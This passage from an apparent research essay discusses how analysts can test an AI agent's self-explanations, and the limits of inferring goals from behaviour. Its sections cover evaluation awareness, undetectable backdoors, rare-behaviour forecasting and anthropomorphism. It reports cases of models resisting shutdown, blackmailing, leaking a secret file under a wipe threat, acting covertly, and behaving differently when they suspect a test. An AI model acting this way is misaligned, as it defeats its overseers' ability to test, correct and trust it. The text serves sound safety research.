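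The volunteers' notes suggest that explanations helped more when GPT-4 had stated a rule that applied directly to the new question, and helped little when the new question changed a condition that the explanation had not mentioned. Some volunteers made wrong predictions because they relied on a persuasive detail. For example, one explanation compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a volunteer wrongly predicted from this that GPT-4 would judge police work dangerous.

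In the same study, explanations raised the accuracy of a weaker model observer by about 31 points and that of a stronger one by about 15. These figures may not be comparable with those for people. On one set of yes/no questions, the weaker observer scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that refusals to predict counted as errors. If so, part of its gain could come from answering more often. The model observers agreed with the volunteers' predictions only about 60% of the time, so they are a poor substitute for people.

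### Why the results differ

The tasks differ in how easily an explanation can cover the change. A patient's description has about ten features that might change, so a sentence naming the two most important will often be relevant. A prompt from a real conversation can run to thousands of characters, and an investigator might edit any part of it. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why their results were less favourable than those of Mayne and colleagues.

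The behaviour being explained also differs. A model that classifies patients probably applies much the same criteria to each patient, so a general statement of those criteria is a good explanation. CHIVE selects behaviour that surprised its screener, such as Gemma's arithmetic slip. A model's usual account of how it works is least likely to cover such cases.

An explanation can add less when the observer already predicts well without it. Mayne and colleagues used five observers that were not the most capable available, and acknowledge that better ones might start from a higher baseline or learn more from the explanations. With CHIVE's trained explanations, whether they helped or hurt prediction depended on the observer. A report that an explanation "improves prediction" is therefore incomplete without the observer's identity and its unaided performance.

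The two tests of self-knowledge also measure different things. Karvonen and colleagues gave the outsider thousands of experimental results about the model it had to predict, which may have let it catch up. Mayne and colleagues took the substitute explanation from another model that had only happened to give the same answer. Both results can be right if a model starts with a slight advantage in describing its own criteria and an outsider can learn those criteria from enough data.

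For an outside investigator, an agent's self-explanation is therefore worth having and testing. It tends to help when the agent applies a stable rule to a few known features, and it is least reliable for the odd behaviour that usually prompts an investigation.

### A protocol for testing an explanation

These studies mostly average over thousands of cases to evaluate methods of producing explanations. An analyst can use the same logic on a smaller scale to test one explanation of one agent. For example, CHIVE attributes the randomNum error to parameter names that suggest a range. CHIVE's own judge checked this explanation against the experiments that had led to it, so it still needs to be tested on new ones.

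1. **Fix the explanation.** Write it down with its range of use, and do not change it during the test. For randomNum, the range might be Gemma-3-27B explaining short functions with two parameters.
2. **Get new edits from someone else.** The investigator has already tried "upper" and "lower", so a colleague who has not seen the results might choose "high" and "low", or "x" and "y". Some of the edits should be ones for which the explanation and the obvious guess disagree. If they always agree, the gain will be zero however good the explanation is.
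3. **Record the baseline.** An observer who has seen the transcript but not the explanation predicts the result of each edit. The observer should be as capable as the people or models who will use the explanation.
4. **Record predictions with the explanation.** These should be definite enough to fail, such as "at least half the answers will be wrong with 'high' and 'low', and fewer than a fifth with 'x' and 'y'". The same observer can make them after the baseline predictions, or a second observer of similar ability can make them separately.
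5. **Add a rival explanation.** A third set of predictions, based on a plausible alternative or another model's explanation, shows how much of the gain comes from general information about the task.
6. **Run every edit.** Use fresh samples, including for the original prompt, and the same yes/no question throughout.
7. **Report all the predictions.** Include the ones that failed and the ones that the explanation made worse.

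The last step matters because a gain can hide a great deal of harm. Hase and Potts call an explanation "actively helpful" when it turns a wrong prediction into a right one and "actively harmful" when it does the reverse. If an explanation corrects h predictions and spoils s of them, out of n edits, the gain and its approximate 95% margin are

```
gain   = (h − s) / n
margin = 1.96 × √( h + s − (h − s)²/n ) / n
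```

Suppose an explanation corrects 15 of an observer's 100 predictions but introduces 5 new errors. The net gain is 10 points, with a margin of error of about 8.5, so the explanation probably helps. If another explanation corrects 30 predictions but introduces 20 new errors, the net gain is again 10 points, but the margin is almost 14 and the true gain could be zero. The second explanation also introduces four times as many new errors as the first.

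When an agent works for days, the analyst may manage only five or six new experiments. These are too few to measure a gain, so it makes sense to use them to test the edits where the explanation's predictions are most surprising. One clearly failed prediction is enough to show that the explanation, or its stated range, needs revision.

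## How a simple explanation can fit the experiments and still be wrong

A correct prediction supports every explanation that implies it, including ones the analyst never considered. An explanation can therefore predict the results of new experiments well and still mislead the people who rely on it.

### Goals and errors can trade places

Suppose the agent in the apple corridor takes the green apple unless the red one is more than five steps nearer. At least four explanations of the agent's goal fit this behaviour.

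| What the agent wants | How well it pursues this |
|---|---|
| Green apples | Imperfectly, because it overlooks distant ones |
| Any apple and a short walk, with green worth five extra steps | Perfectly |
| Red apples and long walks | As badly as possible, because it always picks the option it likes least |
| Nothing | It has no goal to pursue and follows a fixed rule |

All four imply the same choice in every corridor, so no experiment on the agent's choices can separate them.

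*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves a general version of this. The paper is about machines that infer people's wishes from their behaviour, but the mathematics applies to any agent. A planner, p, turns a goal, R, into behaviour, π, so that p(R) = π. For any behaviour and any goal, at least one planner produces that behaviour from that goal, since a planner can ignore the goal it is given. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any goal, even if an observer knows what the agent would do in every situation.

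The obvious remedy is Occam's razor, a preference for the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the goal. Three absurd pairs do well on this measure:

- a planner that always produces π, with no goal;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a goal that rewards doing whatever π does;
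- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a goal that penalises doing whatever π does.

A short program can build each of these from any other pair that produces π, so none is much longer than the shortest such pair. Likewise, if a sensible pair explains the behaviour, so does the opposite goal with a planner that aims for the opposite of its goal, and this second pair is only a few symbols longer. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that inferring goals takes "normative assumptions", which are prior beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. People must already share some of these, since they often agree about one another's mistakes.

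Armstrong and Mindermann give only informal reasons for their claim that the account people would find sensible is longer than the absurd ones, and they call it a conjecture. Critics reply that the sensible account could be the shortest way to generate the behaviour. For a chess program, "it searches for moves that lead to a win" is far shorter than a list of its moves in every position, and each absurd pair has to contain either that description or the list.

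Critics also object that the same argument would undermine physics, since someone could split the history of the universe into laws that do nothing and "initial conditions" that list every event. Nobody doubts physics for that reason. But physicists mainly need laws that predict what happens, which corresponds to finding π. Splitting π into a goal and errors is a further step that no prediction about the agent can test. Even if the critics are right about the absurd pairs, simplicity gives little reason to prefer a goal to its opposite, and no obvious reason to prefer the first row of the table to the second.

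The causal summary "it takes green unless red is more than five steps nearer" is correct under all four accounts. An analyst can go wrong by shortening it to "it wants green apples" and using that to predict how a different agent will behave. If the next version can see farther, the first account implies that it will walk any distance to a green apple, while the second implies that its behaviour won't change.

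Assumptions about an agent's competence narrow the possible explanations of its behaviour. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if an agent always acts optimally, an observer who can choose its environments needs only a few to remove the important ambiguity. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, obtain a similar result for agents with an incentive to vary their choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out how far an agent can depart from the standard assumptions before the inferences fail. However, *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) expresses doubt that such assumptions hold for language-model agents.

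An analyst can also try to remove the supposed source of error, for example by bringing the distant green apple into plain view. If the agent then walks to it, poor sight becomes the better explanation. This reasoning relies on the modest normative assumption that agents make fewer mistakes when they see more.

### The same record, different beliefs

Knowing the goal would not be enough either, because an agent's choices also depend on what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that chooses between two treatments to get the best average outcome. It has learned exactly how its usual patients fare under each. We want to predict what it would choose for patients whose blood pressure a second drug controls. Two models of the world both fit everything the system has seen, but they give different predictions for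 these patients. The recovery rates below follow from the paper's equations.

| Patients | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Usual patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| With the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| With the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An unmeasured trait, such as general fitness, influences both blood pressure and recovery. The recovery of patients with naturally good blood pressure is therefore a poor guide to the recovery of patients whose blood pressure is good because of a drug. An observer cannot tell from the system's record which model it has learned, and so cannot tell which treatment it would choose. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when a record does rule out a choice, which is more likely if the new condition was already common in the record. They also prove that an observer cannot infer from behaviour alone how harmful the system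 believes its decisions to be.

An analyst who can present the system with such a patient can easily solve the problem by doing so and observing the response. The limit matters when the analyst cannot stage the situation, or when people apply a summary to conditions that were not tested.

### When the agent recognises the test

Experiments are a guide to ordinary use only if the agent behaves the same way in both. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, can make its behaviour differ. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro's output often raised the possibility that the shutdown notice was part of the challenge.

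Models are moderately good at spotting tests when someone asks them to. Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, had 37 open models judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. The best model scored an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people in an earlier study, and 24 of the models beat chance. Some of the models' performance came from responding to layout. When the prompts' layout and purpose varied independently, the best score fell to 0.622, and one model dropped from 0.676 to 0.508, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing.

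Models mention a possible test much less often when they aren't asked about it. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, gave six open models questions from an honesty test and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses. Yet a probe, a simple formula applied to a model's internal activity, separated test prompts from ordinary conversations in all six, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. The probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the response would mention a test, with correlations always below 0.19. A response that doesn't mention a test is therefore poor evidence that the model took the scene to be real, as the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) also acknowledges.

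*Where we are on evaluation awareness* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 voiced suspicions that it was being tested 10% to 15% of the time in behavioural audits, compared with 1% to 3% for earlier models. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model so often remarked that it was in a test.

The effect on behaviour can vary in direction. A speaker in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* recounts that when Anthropic suppressed features inside Sonnet 4.5 that were active on fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. This suggests that suspicion had been improving its behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) notes that the suppression had this effect only in some cases.

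Nayan and colleagues changed the wording of harmful requests. On average, 35 models complied with 18.0% of the original requests, with 12.2% when told that the situation was real, and with 13.2% when told that a grader would assess the response. Calling the situation hypothetical raised one model's compliance by 30 percentage points. Since "real" and "graded" both made the models more careful, a single scale from test to reality cannot explain the results. Nayan and colleagues argue that test scores overstate safety, which would mean that models behave more safely when they recognise a test. The "graded" result fits this, but the other two suggest the opposite, since some models were less careful when told the situation was hypothetical, and models were on average more careful when told it was real. However, a model may well take an assurance that a situation is real as a sign of a test.

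Findings also conflict on how much a model's stated suspicion affects its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues in which stated suspicion had little effect on what reasoning models did. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Schoen and colleagues in which inserting or removing such reasoning changed the rate of covert actions. So an analyst has to measure the effect for the agent and the behaviour in question.

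Some prompt edits also have two effects at once because they change how often the agent suspects a test. Suppose an agent suspects a test in 20% of runs, and leaks a secret file in 5% of those runs and 30% of the others. The analyst adds a memo about a plan to wipe the agent. The memo raises the leak rate to 50% in runs where the agent doesn't suspect a test, but it is so melodramatic that the agent now suspects one in 60% of runs.

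```
before:  0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%
after:   0.4 × 50% + 0.6 × 5% = 23%
```

The measured rate falls by 2 points, although the threat has a strong effect on an agent that believes it. An equally melodramatic memo about somebody else can serve as a control. If it arouses the same suspicion without affecting the motive, the rate is 0.4 × 30% + 0.6 × 5% = 15%. Comparing 23% with 15% correctly shows that the threat raises the rate, but the 8-point difference still underestimates the effect on an agent that believes the threat, because the agent is suspicious in most runs.

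Better test scenarios reduce evaluation awareness. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* reports that awareness depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario looked. It disappeared when the researchers removed instructions that asked the model to reflect on its own thinking. UK AISI has built a tool that simulates realistic deployment to reduce this awareness.

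Analysts can also exclude the runs in which a model wrote that it suspected a test, then check whether the result holds. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) compared cues about a preferred answer that came from the user with cues that came from a tool. The models' reasoning reflected the user's cues more openly, but the models also suspected a test more often in those runs. The gap remained after the exclusion, and for Kimi K2.6 it widened from 0.215 to 0.241. This check misses any suspicion that the models didn't write down. It can also introduce bias, because the remaining runs may differ from the excluded ones in other ways.

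### Triggers that no test will find

Moore's theorem already allows for an agent that changes its behaviour after the longest test. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about deliberate tampering. Whoever trains a classifier can give it a backdoor, a hidden rule that lets anyone who knows a secret change the model's output on any input by altering that input slightly. No efficient tester who only submits inputs and reads outputs can find even one input on which the tampered model differs from a clean one.

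The proof assumes that nobody can forge standard digital signatures in a feasible amount of computing time, an assumption much of internet security also relies on. "Efficient" excludes testers with unlimited computing power. A further result covers testers who can read every weight, but only for certain simple types of network and under a different cryptographic assumption.

The tests give no warning of this failure, because their results are clean with or without the backdoor. However, the theorem concerns what an attacker could do and gives no reason to think that ordinary training produces such triggers by accident. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) argues that backdoors planted through tampered training data are not of this kind. If that is right, there is more hope of detecting them.

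Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) show in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* how to remove backdoors without first finding them, but only for tasks whose correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. An analyst who distrusts an agent's makers will probably learn more from evidence about how they trained it than from further tests.

### Behaviour too rare for the sample

Rare behaviour is easier to handle when no attacker is trying to trigger it. If the behaviour never appears in 3,000 responses, its true rate could still be almost one in 1,000, and a service that answers ten million requests a day could then produce it thousands of times a day.

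Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the risk from prompts that nobody has tried. For each test prompt, they find the probability p that the model produces the behaviour. Often p can be far too small to observe by sampling, but if the behaviour is a particular text, they can calculate p from the probabilities the model gives to each word. The worst prompt in a batch is the one with the largest p. Its score, −log(−log p), rises in roughly a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, so an analyst can fit the line to a small batch and extend it to larger ones. The figures below are invented, and the last three rows follow from the first two.

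| Prompts | Probability of the behaviour on the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in a billion |
| 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 100,000 | about 1 in 460 |
| 1,000,000 | about 1 in 60 |

Someone who tested only 1,000 prompts would see no sign of a problem. Jones and colleagues report successful forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested. Their method requires future prompts to resemble the tested ones, so it does not cover users who deliberately search for a bad prompt, and it would miss a backdoor.

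### The agent or its surroundings change

A summary that is right about the tested agent may be wrong about its successor. Heidari and colleagues compared versions of Olmo3-32B, a model whose intermediate versions are public, and found some sign of test awareness in 0.9% of responses from the base version and 6.1% from the final reasoning version. A change like this could alter the effect of an edit even if the model's response to the edited feature stayed the same.

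A long run adds causes that a short test leaves out, because everything the agent has read so far can influence its next step. Other agents add more causes. One agent in the Hugging Face attack gave its peers' participation as a reason to continue, and nobody could have found that cause by testing the agent alone.

Such changes show up when predictions that used to succeed begin to fail. To detect them, an analyst can keep a few edits with known results, including some near the limits of the explanation's range, and rerun them after every update. For randomNum, five sets of parameter names with 30 responses each would show whether a new version still makes the mistake for the same reason. The analyst can also try the same edits at the end of a long history or in a setting with other agents.

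### Reading human motives into behaviour

Many proposed explanations of AI behaviour are motives. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on AI "scheming" (the covert, strategic pursuit of goals that developers did not intend) with attempts in the 1970s to teach language to apes. They argue that the ape researchers attributed too many human traits to the animals, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a strong theory, and that research on scheming should avoid the same mistakes.

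The psychologist Herbert Terrace, who had led one of those projects, in effect retracted its claims. After studying recordings of Nim, the project's chimpanzee, he concluded that many of Nim's signs copied what his teachers had just signed. A prompt can cue a model's behaviour in a similar way. For example, the instruction about pursuing goals accounted for much of Claude Opus 4.1's blackmail.

The categories an analyst uses can also make a model appear to have a particular motive. *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (2026) let models pay for safety information before they acted, then sorted their written reasons by type. Any reason that contained a comparison counted as "expected value", and every prompt supplied payoffs and probabilities to compare. The paper concedes that this rule partly explains why the category dominated. It claims to measure decisions, not motives,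 and it tests its labels against how the models behaved when the prompts were edited.

A common defence is that words such as "believes" and "wants" only have to be useful for prediction. Bellot and colleagues, following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold makes food scarce. That description helps predict how bears will respond to a warmer climate, whatever goes on in a bear's head.

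*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) explains why beliefs are harder to infer from behaviour in language models than in animals. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants to feed, flee, fight or mate, and then infer its beliefs from its actions. A language model's drives and beliefs are both uncertain, so many combinations of the two fit the same action. A model that only converses also takes no actions to compare with its words, though an agent that uses tools does.

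The charge is therefore strong against a motive inferred from one striking transcript and much weaker against a claim tied to experiments. An analyst can check a motive by replacing it with a list of edits and predicted results, and should drop it if nothing testable is left. "It resists shutdown in order to finish its task" passes this check, because it implies that the resistance will stop once the task is done, and Google DeepMind found that it did. Avoiding such language altogether would also have a drawback, since the idea for the experiment came from thinking about an unfinished task.

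### What access to the internals could settle

Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) argues that black-box tests for deception are becoming less useful as models learn to recognise them, and that evaluators need to see inside the models. Looking inside is most promising for detecting suspicion that an agent doesn't voice, because two agents can write the same words when only one has recognised the test.

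The evidence so far is suggestive. Before releasing Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic used a natural-language autoencoder to look for awareness of being tested in 16 evaluations. *AI Safety at the Frontier* reports that the measured rate exceeded 5% in ten evaluations, and that in seven of those the model had never mentioned a test. But the same measure gave about 4% on ordinary use, so a rate just above 5% could be noise. Probes can pick up the layout of a prompt instead of awareness. Heidari and colleagues tested theirs on ordinary conversations and benchmark questions, which also differ in layout. Nayan and colleagues cite work by Devbunova in which probes trained on such a contrast mostly tracked the layout.

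Changing the internal activity gives better evidence than reading it, for the same reason that moving the apple is better than watching it. The Sonnet 4.5 result came from such a change, but the edit was crude. Some of the suppressed features concerned fiction and machine-generated text, so the model could have misbehaved for reasons unrelated to tests. Strong changes can also damage a model. In the study by Heidari and colleagues, they made Qwen3-32B return empty responses. Researchers can check for general damage by making random changes of the same size.

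A network's internals might also help to separate goals from errors, for instance if one part stored a target and another part used it to choose actions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* looks directly for goal-related representations of this sort. It is unproven whether such evidence could settle a dispute like the one about green apples, and treating the stored target as the agent's real goal would be another normative assumption.

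The tools that did not help Karvonen and colleagues are most needed when no prompt edit can supply the answer, which is also when it is hardest to check whether the tools are right. Researchers get round this by building models with a known property. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes a model that adds type annotations to its code in tests but not in ordinary use. Steering the model's internal activity towards "ordinary use" reduced the habit. Success with a planted habit may not carry over to an unplanted suspicion of being tested, just as the tools' success in auditing games did not carry over to ordinary behaviour.
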